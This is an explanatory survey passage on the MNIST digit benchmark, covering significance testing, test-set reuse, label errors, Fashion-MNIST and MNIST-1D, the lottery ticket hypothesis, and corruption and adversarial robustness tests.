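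*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists the test digits misread by four of the best systems of the time. Only eight digits were misread by all four. A majority vote among the systems would have made 35 mistakes, against 42 for the best single one, the convolutional network that Simard and colleagues trained on elastic distortions. By resampling the test set many times with replacement, Keysers estimated a 94% probability that the vote was really better. The paired formula gives a similar result. The network misread 13 images that the vote got right, and the vote misread 6 that the network got right, so the difference is 7/√19, or 1.6 standard deviations, just short of the 1.7 required.

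When the counts are very small, the formula sets too low a bar for significance. Yadav and Bottou remark that four additional mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call a classifier worse. The formula gives that result only if there are no disagreements in the other direction. Even then, if the two classifiers were equally good, all four disagreements would go against that classifier one time in 16, which is more than 5%. Five disagreements, all against it, would be safer, since the chance of that is one in 32.

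### Why rankings outlast error rates

A 95% test gives a false alarm up to one time in 20, so a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some "improvement" by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons and tests each comparison at that stricter level.

In the example with 200 and 170 mistakes, a fair coin would produce a difference of 4.2 standard deviations about 11 times in a million. Dividing 0.05 by that probability gives K = 4,545, so the conclusion that the first classifier is worse would hold even as one of 4,545 comparisons on the same test set. The estimate of the first classifier's error rate is much less robust to repeated testing. After only 50 experiments, its corrected interval is 2% ± 0.5%, or roughly 150 to 250 mistakes, which includes the second classifier's 170.

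The difference arises because an absolute error rate depends on how hard the 10,000 images are, and the paired comparison mostly cancels this out. The correction assumes that researchers fix the K comparisons in advance, but in practice they design new classifiers after seeing old scores, which requires a larger correction. The figure of 4,545 applies to a pair of classifiers that make mostly the same mistakes. For the pair that disagrees on 230 images, the difference would remain significant after correcting for at most two comparisons.

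*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that modern image classifiers are highly similar, and that this similarity keeps a test set useful for longer, both in theory and in experiments.

### Fifty thousand fresh digits

By 2019 hundreds of publications had reported results on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Even if no researcher trains on the test images, researchers keep and pass on the designs that score well on them, so over many papers the designs can gradually come to fit the test set. Yadav and Bottou call this danger "testing set rot". The 50,000 test digits that the Bell Laboratories group never distributed could not have influenced anyone's choices. Yadav and Bottou trained ten classifiers on the ordinary MNIST training set and tested them on both groups of test digits. Four of the classifiers came from code published for an online MNIST challenge.

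| Classifier | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| One hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Challenge network B | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Challenge network D | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| Challenge network C | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
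| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Challenge ensemble A (three networks) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks of a kind developed for photographs. All ten classifiers did worse on the recovered digits. Each classifier's error on the reconstructed copies of the official test digits was within 0.01 percentage points of its error on the originals, so the reconstruction of the images did not cause the drop in performance.

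The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the recovered digits as on the official ones. LeNet-5 swapped places with challenge network B, and VGG-11 with ResNet-18. In each pair, the official scores had differed by 0.04 percentage points, or four images. The best classifier was the same on both sets.

Choosing settings on the official test digits worked nearly as well as choosing them on the recovered ones. The best number of neighbours and the best support vector machine settings were the same on both sets. The best hidden layer had 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but paired tests showed no significant difference between any sizes from 300 to 1,100.

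### Overuse, writers or luck

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split this kind of gap into three parts. Let S be the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the sources from which they come. Writing L for the error of one classifier,

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows if researchers fit their methods to the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images come from a harder source, and the third is the luck of the draw in the new set. (Luck in the old set falls in the first bracket, along with the effects of reuse.)

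Chance could plausibly explain these gaps in test error on MNIST. The gap for LeNet-5 is 0.26 points, about 2.6 times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two independent samples of these sizes. For the ensemble, the ratio is only 1.5. All ten gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because all ten classifiers were tested on the same 10,000 official digits. If those digits happen to be slightly easy, all ten classifiers would have lower error on them.

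The mix of students and Census workers cannot explain much of the difference in error, because students wrote half of the official digits and about 49% of the recovered ones. The same 250 students contributed to both sets, but the Census workers differed. The official set's Census digits come from 48 people and the recovered set's from more than 200 others, so the official set would be easier if those 48 were unusually neat.

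Keysers's lists suggest that the Census digits contribute more to the total test error than Yadav and Bottou thought. His four systems made 215 mistakes in total, 62 of them on the Census half. The best system made 18 of its 42 mistakes there. If LeNet-5's mistakes split in the average proportion, about 24 of its 82 fell on Census digits, and that number would have to double to account for the whole gap. Neat handwriting seems unlikely to make that much difference, though it could account for part of the gap.

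The methods that people tuned most on MNIST don't have the largest gaps in the table, though we would expect them to if overuse were the cause. Nearest neighbours has almost nothing to tune, and its gap is 0.24 points. The four challenge entries, which were built to do well on MNIST, have gaps of 0.08 to 0.11 points. This comparison is rough because the methods differ so much in overall error.

QMNIST records who wrote each digit, which makes a cleaner test possible. The official and recovered student digits come from the same people, apparently split at random, so different writers could not explain a gap on those digits alone. Yadav and Bottou report only totals, not results for the student digits alone. They conclude that test-set rot exists but is "far less severe than feared", and that a shift in the data is much more dangerous than overusing a good test set.

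### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues had asked the same question about two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They said the ideal experiment would use a second test set that the original creators had split off at random and hidden for years, but they knew of none for either benchmark. The lost MNIST digits are, by accident, close to such a test set.

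They had to collect new images instead, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection, and two of them labelled the pictures, as students had done for the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check them.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than on MNIST, but the classifiers ranked in almost the same order. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A classifier with 90% on the old test set therefore gets about 79% on the new one, and a classifier with 95% gets about 88%, so a gain of five points becomes a gain of more than eight. The corresponding slope on ImageNet was 1.1. Gains were therefore larger on the new images in both cases, whereas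 they should have shrunk if later classifiers had merely fitted the old test set.

Recht and colleagues therefore blamed the distribution gap, meaning that their new pictures were slightly harder. They noted that overuse could still have caused an equal loss for all classifiers, since that would not change the slope. They also showed that the selection of images has a large effect. When they built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily the workers had recognised the object, average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets.

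*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the ImageNet drop to this selection. Recht's group had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of workers who accepted each picture, but only about ten workers judged each one. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time and be mistaken for coins that always do. In the same way, some doubtful photographs were accepted more often by chance than they would have been by a larger group. With 40 new workers per picture, the average acceptance was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction for the bias, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

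The recovered MNIST digits are free of this particular bias, since nobody selected them by how readable they looked.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

MNIST has no separate validation set, the held-out images used to choose settings before running a system on the test set. Keysers complained that this encourages "training on the testing data". One of his four systems avoided the problem because its designers chose every setting on the USPS postal digits before running it once on MNIST, where its error was 0.54%.

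Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set by doing it deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including MNIST-1D, a harder variant of MNIST that replaces images with one-dimensional signals and on which their networks got only 54% to 65% right. In each of 30 runs, they made a fresh split of the data and trained each network with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random starting weights. They then compared the model that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test data.

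On MNIST-1D, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points, less than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points, and it disappeared when the same models classified the 2,000 new images from Recht's group. When every network had this advantage, the ranking of the eight MNIST-1D networks did not change. When only one network at a time had it, three of the eight overtook a higher-ranked one.

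Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a mild form of tuning, because each attempt ignores the scores of earlier ones. But Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) also found little overfitting from reuse in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They compared public rankings, which contestants could check repeatedly, with final rankings on data used only once.

An essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracies do not. It adds that even rankings become unreliable for recent models, which train on so much text and so many images from the internet that nobody can be sure which test examples they have already seen. A paired test does not solve this problem, because one of the two classifiers may have memorised the answers.

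### Digits with the wrong label

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten popular test sets. They used a small convolutional network to predict each test image's label after training it only on other images. They also estimated how often each label had been given in place of another, and flagged the images whose labels conflicted most strongly with the network's predictions.

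In MNIST the program flagged 100 images. Five online workers judged each one, choosing the official label, the network's preferred alternative, both or neither. At least three workers upheld the official label for 85 images. Of the other 15, a majority preferred the network's label for ten and thought neither label fitted for three, and the remaining two had no majority. Those 15 errors in 10,000 test images give a rate of 0.15%, the lowest of the ten test sets. CIFAR-10 had 54 errors in 10,000 images, and ImageNet had 2,916 in 50,000.

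Because of these 15 images, even a reader who always gave the answer that most people see would have a test error of at least 0.10%, since ten of the images have a clear alternative to their label. The five unclear ones could raise that to 0.15%. The best average results, at about 0.13%, are already in this range. The committee with 0.09% error made only nine mistakes, so it must have agreed with at least one label that the workers rejected.

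The floor is approximate because Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the workers' corrections are wrong. The workers also checked only the flagged images, so the remaining 9,900 may contain other errors.

*Confident Learning* (2019) used the same method to find blatant label errors in MNIST's training set too. A classifier can agree with a wrong label by luck, or because it has learned the habits of the people who labelled the data. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on ImageNet and saw the effect of such habits. Correcting the labels of the whole test set left the ranking largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the classifier that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the one that ranked last moved to first.

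Keysers found test digits that could equally be a 3 or a 5, or a 4 or a 9, and concluded that no method could reach zero error except by chance. One digit that all four of his systems misread is labeled 9. Keysers would prefer a classifier that calls it a 4, although the benchmark counts that as a mistake.

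## Why a high score says little about vision

Even if every label in MNIST were indisputable, a classifier that matched them all would do little of what people ordinarily mean by seeing. To recognise a mug in a photograph of a kitchen, a program has to find the mug, separate it from the clutter behind it, and cope with its distance, its angle and the light. MNIST's makers did nearly all of this work in advance, using a program to isolate, scale and centre each digit. The classifier only has to decide which of the ten digits it is.

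### What the preprocessing leaves to do

MNIST digits all have about the same size and position, so a single pixel can reveal a lot about which digit an image shows. The data scientist David Robinson wrote a short program, *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017), that scores each pixel by how often an image of one digit has more ink there than an image of another. It compares only the digits 0 to 4, ten of the 45 possible pairs, and uses one image in 20. Han Xiao, then a researcher at the online clothing retailer Zalando, cited it in the announcement of a rival dataset, *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), as evidence that most pairs of digits "can be distinguished pretty well by just one pixel".

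*Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021), a blog post, tests the claim on all 45 pairs of digits. For each pair, it tries every pixel, keeps the one that best splits the training images, and measures that pixel's accuracy on the test images, where guessing gets about 50%. One pixel tells a 0 from a 1 with 99% accuracy, presumably because it lies where a 1 has its stroke and a 0 has its hole. For a 3 and a 5, the best pixel reaches only 76%. Accuracy reaches 90% for 15 of the 45 pairs, so the claim is true of "most pairs" only if "pretty well" includes accuracies below 90%.

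A weighted sum over all the pixels does far better. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, asked which pairs of digits a linear boundary can split without a single mistake. That means looking for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

w · x + b ≥ 1 for every image x of one digit, and w · x + b ≤ −1 for every image x of the other

A standard solver either finds a linear boundary between two digits or proves that none exists. In the training set, such a boundary exists for 38 of the 45 pairs, including 0 and 1, which together have 12,665 images. The seven exceptions are 8 paired with 2, 3 or 5, 3 paired with 2 or 5, and 9 paired with 4 or 7. Adding the test images changes none of these results. All 45 pairs are separable in the test set alone, but this means much less because a boundary with 785 adjustable numbers can usually split about a thousand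 points even if their labels are random. The full task is harder than any pair. In the training set, no linear boundary separates any one digit from the other nine.

Classifiers can also learn the digits from few examples. Michael Nielsen, who wrote an online textbook on neural networks, found that several classifiers got nearly 75% right after training on 100 images, ten of each digit, instead of 60,000.

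A classifier can even do well on MNIST without knowing which pixels are neighbours. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024), a study of quantum machine learning, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's figures for typical test errors. A sensibly designed convolutional network gets about 0.6% of the digits wrong. A fully connected network, to which the order of the pixels makes no difference, gets about 1.4% wrong, or 1.1% with extra measures against overfitting. So a fully connected network can label more than 98% of the digits correctly even if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, which would make the digits unreadable to a person.

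### Clothing in the same format

Xiao gave three reasons to replace MNIST: it is too easy, researchers overuse it, and it does not represent modern computer vision. *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (Xiao, 2018) describes how the idea began. Xiao's manager had asked for a survey of networks that generate images, but the digits they generated all looked equally good, so Xiao could not use MNIST to choose between them. Xiao tried pictures from Zalando's catalogue instead, and saved them in MNIST's format to avoid writing new loading code.

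*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses exactly the same format as MNIST, including the numbers of images, pixels and classes, so running an MNIST program on it only requires changing the download address. The classes are T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. The images come from front-view product photographs, which a program trimmed, shrank until the longer side measured 28 pixels, centred and inverted, making the light studio background dark. White products are missing because they barely showed against the light background.

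Xiao and his coauthors then ran the same classifiers on both sets, averaging over five runs. These are their results for a few of them, as test errors:

| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, up to ten questions deep | 12.7% | 20.2% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| One hidden layer of 100 units | about 3% | 12.9% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | 2.2% | 11.0% |
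| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 2.7% | 10.3% |

The decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. The Gaussian kernel, like the fourth power in the Bell Laboratories machine, measures how similar two images are, but it uses the distance between them.

Every classifier's error rate is roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, which leaves far more room for improvement. But Fashion-MNIST does not obviously distinguish better between methods. Moving from the linear machine to the best kernel removes more than two thirds of the errors on MNIST, but only about a third on Fashion-MNIST. The polynomial kernel beats the Gaussian kernel by 50 images on MNIST and trails it by 70 on Fashion-MNIST.

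The single-pixel argument is a poor reason to prefer Fashion-MNIST. The 2021 blog post ran the same test on that dataset and found 33 pairs of classes that one pixel separates with at least 90% accuracy, more than twice as many as on MNIST. Sneakers and trousers, for example, hardly overlap. Fashion-MNIST is harder because a small group of its garments look alike. The best pixel for telling a coat from a shirt is right only 67% of the time, and a classifier that has ruled out trousers, bags and boots still has to choose between the two.

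The new dataset therefore deals with Xiao's first complaint but does much less about the third. Like the digits, each garment appears alone, centred and at a standard size on an empty background. At a talk in Berlin, an audience member asked Xiao whether researchers who didn't want to work on real problems would now say they had checked their model on two MNISTs. In a review of the dataset's first year, Xiao replied by pointing to the 247 papers that had already used it. That count shows that the dataset was popular but doesn't answer the question.

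### MNIST-1D

In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Sam Greydanus (2020) introduced MNIST-1D, a dataset smaller than MNIST and intended to give different kinds of classifier clearly different scores. (Dmitry Kobak joined as coauthor of a later version.) Greydanus drew ten templates by hand, each a list of 12 numbers that looks like a digit when plotted as a line. A program makes each example by adding 36 to 60 blank points to a template, moving and scaling the digit at random, adding smooth noise and a constant tilt, and sampling the result at 40 points. The standard set has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, each about one twentieth the size of an MNIST image.

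| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Recurrent network (reads the signal in order) | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Human expert | – | 96% | about 30% |

On MNIST, the accuracies of the fully connected and convolutional networks are less than a point apart, while on MNIST-1D the gap is 26 points. The random shift in MNIST-1D is probably the main reason. The digit can start almost anywhere in the signal, which favours a network that applies the same filters at every position. MNIST digits are centred, which removes most of the advantage of convolution.

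The shuffled column is a control, for which Greydanus put the 40 points of every signal into the same random order. This destroys the shapes but keeps all the numbers. The linear and fully connected classifiers did as well as before. The convolutional network's accuracy dropped 38 percentage points, to below that of the fully connected one, because it relies on local patterns that the shuffling had destroyed. Human accuracy fell from 96% to about 30%.

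Greydanus's MNIST figures are a little generous, since Xiao and colleagues measured about 93% for the best linear classifiers and Hinton's figure for fully connected networks is under 99%. These differences are far too small to affect the contrast with MNIST-1D. But Greydanus built MNIST-1D to be sensitive to shifts, so a good score on it is evidence about coping with shifts and noise, not about photographs. Researchers still use it, and *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) extends the comparison to newer designs, including residual networks and convolutional networks whose filters skip over points to cover a longer stretch of the signal.

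### Winning tickets

Xiao quotes the saying "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all", along with the reply that a method which does work on MNIST "may still fail on others". The lottery ticket hypothesis is an unusually well-documented test case for both claims, since the same researchers proposed it on small networks and then found where it failed.

It concerns pruning, which means deleting most of a trained network's weights. Researchers had long known that they could remove 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, but that a network built at the smaller size from the beginning trained badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the starting values were the problem. Their procedure was:

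1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the 20% of weights closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
5. Train the smaller network and repeat from step 3.

Frankle and Carbin removed most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained the network again. They tried this first on MNIST, with a fully connected network that had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 266,000 weights. With 21% of its weights left, the network finished learning 38% sooner than the original. With 13.5% left, it was 0.3 percentage points more accurate, and its accuracy fell back to the original's level only at 3.6%. The advantage vanished when the remaining weights were given new random values instead. At 21%, the reinitialised network took 2.5 times as long to learn as the one reset to its starting values,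 and was half a percentage point less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called the successful small networks winning tickets, and conjectured that any dense network with random starting weights contains one.

Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. But in their 2018 paper, Frankle and Carbin found tickets in the deeper networks at high learning rates only if they raised the rate gradually at the start of training, which was an early sign of trouble.

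The procedure failed on ImageNet. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) compared tickets with randomly pruned networks of the same size. On MNIST, the full network got 98.3% right, the ticket 98.2% and the random one 96.7%. With ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the ticket got 73.7%, more than two points below the full network. The random one got 73.1%, so the particular starting weights no longer mattered much.

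Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network with the same starting weights and trained them on the same images in different random orders. They then averaged the two sets of trained weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the copies have reached essentially the same solution, the mixtures work about as well as the copies. The mixtures' error rose by less than a percentage point for the small MNIST network, but to the level of random guessing for every other network they tested. Copies of the larger networks reached the same solution only if they were made after some training, about 3% of the way through for a small CIFAR-10 network and 20% for ResNet-50. Pruning found winning tickets only in networks whose copies reached essentially the same solution.

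The group's remedy, first reported in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), was to change step 4 by resetting the surviving weights to the values they had shortly after training began. When they rewound ResNet-50 to a point 4.4% of the way through training, they could remove 70% of its weights without losing accuracy on ImageNet. The amended hypothesis is that a dense network contains a small trainable part early in training, but not necessarily at the very start.

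The MNIST result was correct, but the natural generalisation from it was wrong. The small digit network was the only one of the set that was stable from its first step, which hid the fact that the result depended on stability. Testing other fully connected networks on MNIST would probably have increased confidence in the original version of the hypothesis. Size also remains a problem, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues.

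### Rankings that do carry over

There is good evidence, though, that model rankings can carry over from one dataset to another. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt points out that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 is much simpler. For years, model builders tried out new designs on CIFAR-10 and scaled up the promising ones. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

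Hardt's evidence does not extend to MNIST, and model rankings on MNIST are probably less likely to carry over to other datasets. Good classifiers differ by only a few images in 10,000 on MNIST, which gives little basis for ranking them, whereas the designs Hardt compared differ by many points of accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Convolution helps a lot on photographs and on MNIST-1D, but it adds less than a point of accuracy on MNIST.

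Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis also differs from Hardt's rankings in that it is a claim about how training works, whereas the rankings compare finished models, each trained in the usual way. A claim about training can depend on the size of the network or the learning rate in ways that a ranking of accuracies would never reveal.

### Who still uses the digits

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues noted that people still searched Google for MNIST more than for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Hajnal still calls it "a fundamental benchmark" in 2026, although *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats it as too easy and essentially solved, at about 99.87% accuracy. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) describe the general danger of keeping such a benchmark in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, which uses data on 3,765 benchmarks. Near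 the ceiling, scores hardly reflect real progress, differences are rarely significant, and further gains come increasingly from fitting the quirks of one dataset.

Users of MNIST seldom explain why they chose it. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), Cech, Wegen and colleagues looked at 15 papers from 2015 onwards that used it. Twelve gave a source for the data and eight showed an example image, but only two discussed whether the digits suited the purpose. Those two were about MNIST itself, one a survey of work on it and the other Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction. The sample is small, and Cech and colleagues say it is not systematic, since they took the top results from Google Scholar.

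In one check, all of the first 100 MNIST images labelled 0 were recognisable zeros, whereas only 26 of the first 100 messages labelled as atheism in a standard newsgroup collection were about atheism. MNIST's labels mean what they appear to mean, but it is doubtful whether results on these digits carry over to other tasks.

MNIST suits experimental hardware because a device with few components can handle only small inputs. Some designers build chips from memristors, components whose electrical resistance stores a weight. Others have used light. Xiao's review describes a 3D-printed stack of layers, made by a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, that bends light towards one of ten detectors, and the brightest detector gives the answer. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) surveyed machine-learning hardware based on new materials and devices. It found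 that this hardware performed worse than ordinary digital chips overall, and particularly on MNIST, and found no trend of improvement.

A linear classifier is a useful baseline for these devices. It gets 88% on the Bell Laboratories list and about 93% in Xiao's comparison, so a new device that labels about 90% of the digits correctly has only matched a very simple method. That result can still matter if the aim was to show that the device computes its weighted sums properly. The informative comparison is then with a software copy of the same network, because the difference between their accuracies is what the hardware loses.

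The problem is worse in quantum machine learning. Researchers mostly simulate quantum computers on ordinary ones, and the simulations can typically handle inputs of only some tens of numbers, far fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Bowles and colleagues drew 15 papers at random from 46 that tested quantum models on MNIST. More than half shrank the images first, and most of the rest put an ordinary neural network layer before the quantum part, which makes it hard to tell which part was responsible for the result. Only four papers used all ten digits. The others separated two, which can be almost trivial, since a linear classifier tells 0 from 1 with nearly 100% accuracy.

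Shrinking the images can ruin the test. At 4 by 4 pixels, about 70% of the test images also appear in the training set, so a program can score well by memorising. Some repetition is unavoidable if each of the 16 pixels is either black or white, because only 65,536 different images are possible, fewer than the 70,000 in MNIST. Another common method replaces the pixels with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. With two such sums, the 3s and 5s become overlapping clusters of points, and Bowles and colleagues consider separating them hardly meaningful. Shrinking also loses MNIST's main advantage, which is that researchers know what a good score on the original images looks like. Accuracies in the 15 papers ranged from 70% to 99.6%, with no common baseline for comparison.

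When Bowles and colleagues compared 12 quantum models with standard classical methods on 160 small datasets, the classical methods did better overall. In a separate search, they found that about 40% of 55 papers had claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one. They included MNIST in their comparison because so many earlier papers had used it. Many fields where nobody would now choose MNIST probably still use it because each new paper needs to be comparable with the last.

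### The case for keeping them

Hinton, as quoted by Bowles and colleagues, defends MNIST on the grounds that the performance of simple networks on it is so well known that it is convenient for testing new learning algorithms "to see if they actually work". This claim is modest and sound. If a new training method leaves a convolutional network with an error of 5% when 0.6% is typical, something is wrong with the method or the code, and the researcher finds out almost at once. According to Greydanus, training a strong classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute. A method that passes this check still needs a harder test.

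Greydanus goes further and compares MNIST to the fruit fly in genetics. Biologists learned much about human heredity from flies, which breed in days and cost almost nothing to feed. Likewise, several innovations that became standard, including the Adam training algorithm and two families of image generators, began as MNIST experiments that researchers later scaled up. The argument is attractive, but the list contains only successes. To know how good a guide MNIST was, we would also need to count the ideas that worked on digits and then failed on photographs, and papers rarely report those.

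A small system lets a researcher change one thing at a time. Greydanus reran the lottery ticket experiment on MNIST-1D in two days, using a "ticket" network that had lost 92% of its weights. Reversing every signal left to right, which keeps neighbouring points together, left the ticket's advantage intact, but shuffling the points hurt it much more. The surviving weights in the first layer were also next to one another more often than chance would predict. Pruning had apparently made a fully connected network more like a convolutional one by keeping the connections that compare neighbouring points.

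On MNIST-1D, the lottery ticket still beat the full network after Greydanus gave it new random starting weights, contrary to what Frankle and Carbin had found on MNIST. One explanation is that local structure helps much more on MNIST-1D, where digits move around, than on centred digits. Greydanus could separate the effect of the pattern of connections from that of their starting values because the experiment was small enough to repeat with each changed in turn. Doing the same on ImageNet would have taken far more compute.

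Greydanus's paper also shows that gains on a small dataset may not carry over to larger ones. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. It clearly beat the standard activation functions on MNIST-1D but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

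## Altered digits as tests of robustness, shortcuts and forgetting

Fashion-MNIST and MNIST-1D replace the digits with harder data. Other researchers kept the digits but altered them to expose weaknesses that a network can have despite 99% accuracy on the ordinary test set. They corrupted the images, made small changes chosen to cause mistakes, added misleading colours, or split the digits into tasks for a network to learn one after another.

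### Corrupted digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made 15 copies of the 10,000 test images, each damaged in a different way. Some corruptions imitate a bad camera (random noise, motion blur), some imitate weather or light (fog, extra brightness), and some shift, tilt or resize the digit. Others draw a zigzag or a dotted line across it, invert a vertical stripe of pixels, or keep only the digit's outline, found with the Canny edge detector. A classifier is trained on ordinary MNIST and scored by its average accuracy on the damaged copies.

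Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions. They made each one severe enough that networks made more mistakes but a person could still read the digit, then dropped those that looked alike or that networks failed on in the same way. They judged readability by eye and reported no measured human score.

An ordinary convolutional network got 99.2% of clean digits right but averaged 90.7% on the 15 corrupted copies of the test set (91.2% if the clean copy is included in the average). More than half of the errors came from two corruptions. The network got 56% of the shifted digits and 67% of the outlines right, but at least 91% on each of the other 13 copies. It did badly on shifted digits because every MNIST training digit is centered. Pooling absorbs a shift of a pixel or two, but the network was never trained on larger shifts.

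Training on the corruptions in MNIST-C raises the score but does little for robustness to new ones. When Mu and Gilmer continued the network's training on the same corruption used in the test, it averaged 99.2% accuracy. Training on all 31 corruptions at once gave 98.0%. But when they trained it on 30 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, and accuracy on striped digits fell from 91% to 75%. A score on MNIST-C therefore measures robustness to unforeseen corruption only if the training images contained nothing similar. The shifted, scaled and sheared copies that the Bell Laboratories group used to train LeNet-5 would not meet this condition.

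*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) presents a method for training classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no input change below a certain size can alter their answer. Among classifiers trained on MNIST, its method had the best average on MNIST-C, though by a smaller margin than on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. MNIST-C was a quick second check alongside a harder test on photographs, and it is hardly useful for more than that in 2026.

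### Small changes chosen to cause mistakes

Unlike a corruption, which is the same for every network, an adversarial example is an image altered slightly, using a particular network's responses, to make that network give a wrong answer. To define "slightly", researchers scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set a budget, ε. An attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The usual budget on MNIST is 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 grey levels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above 0.5 would make the test meaningless, since the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

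Their attack uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it. It starts from a random image within the budget and repeats one step:

new image = clip(image + 0.01 × sign of the gradient)

The sign is +1 for a pixel if adding ink there would raise the loss and −1 if removing ink would. "Clip" returns any pixel that has gone over the budget to its limit. To train a robust network, Mądry and his coauthors looked for the weights that solve

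minimise the average over images of [ the largest loss that any allowed change can cause ]

The attack approximates the largest loss for each training image, and an ordinary training step on the attacked image then adjusts the weights.

An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single large step of this kind. The adversarially trained network got 98.8% of clean digits right and 89.3% right under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10 the same method reached only 45.8% accuracy under attack, even though the budget was 8 grey levels, about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

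A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Mądry's group attacked a few images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the attacks ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture did not cover attacks that do not use gradients, or kinds of change that the budget does not describe.

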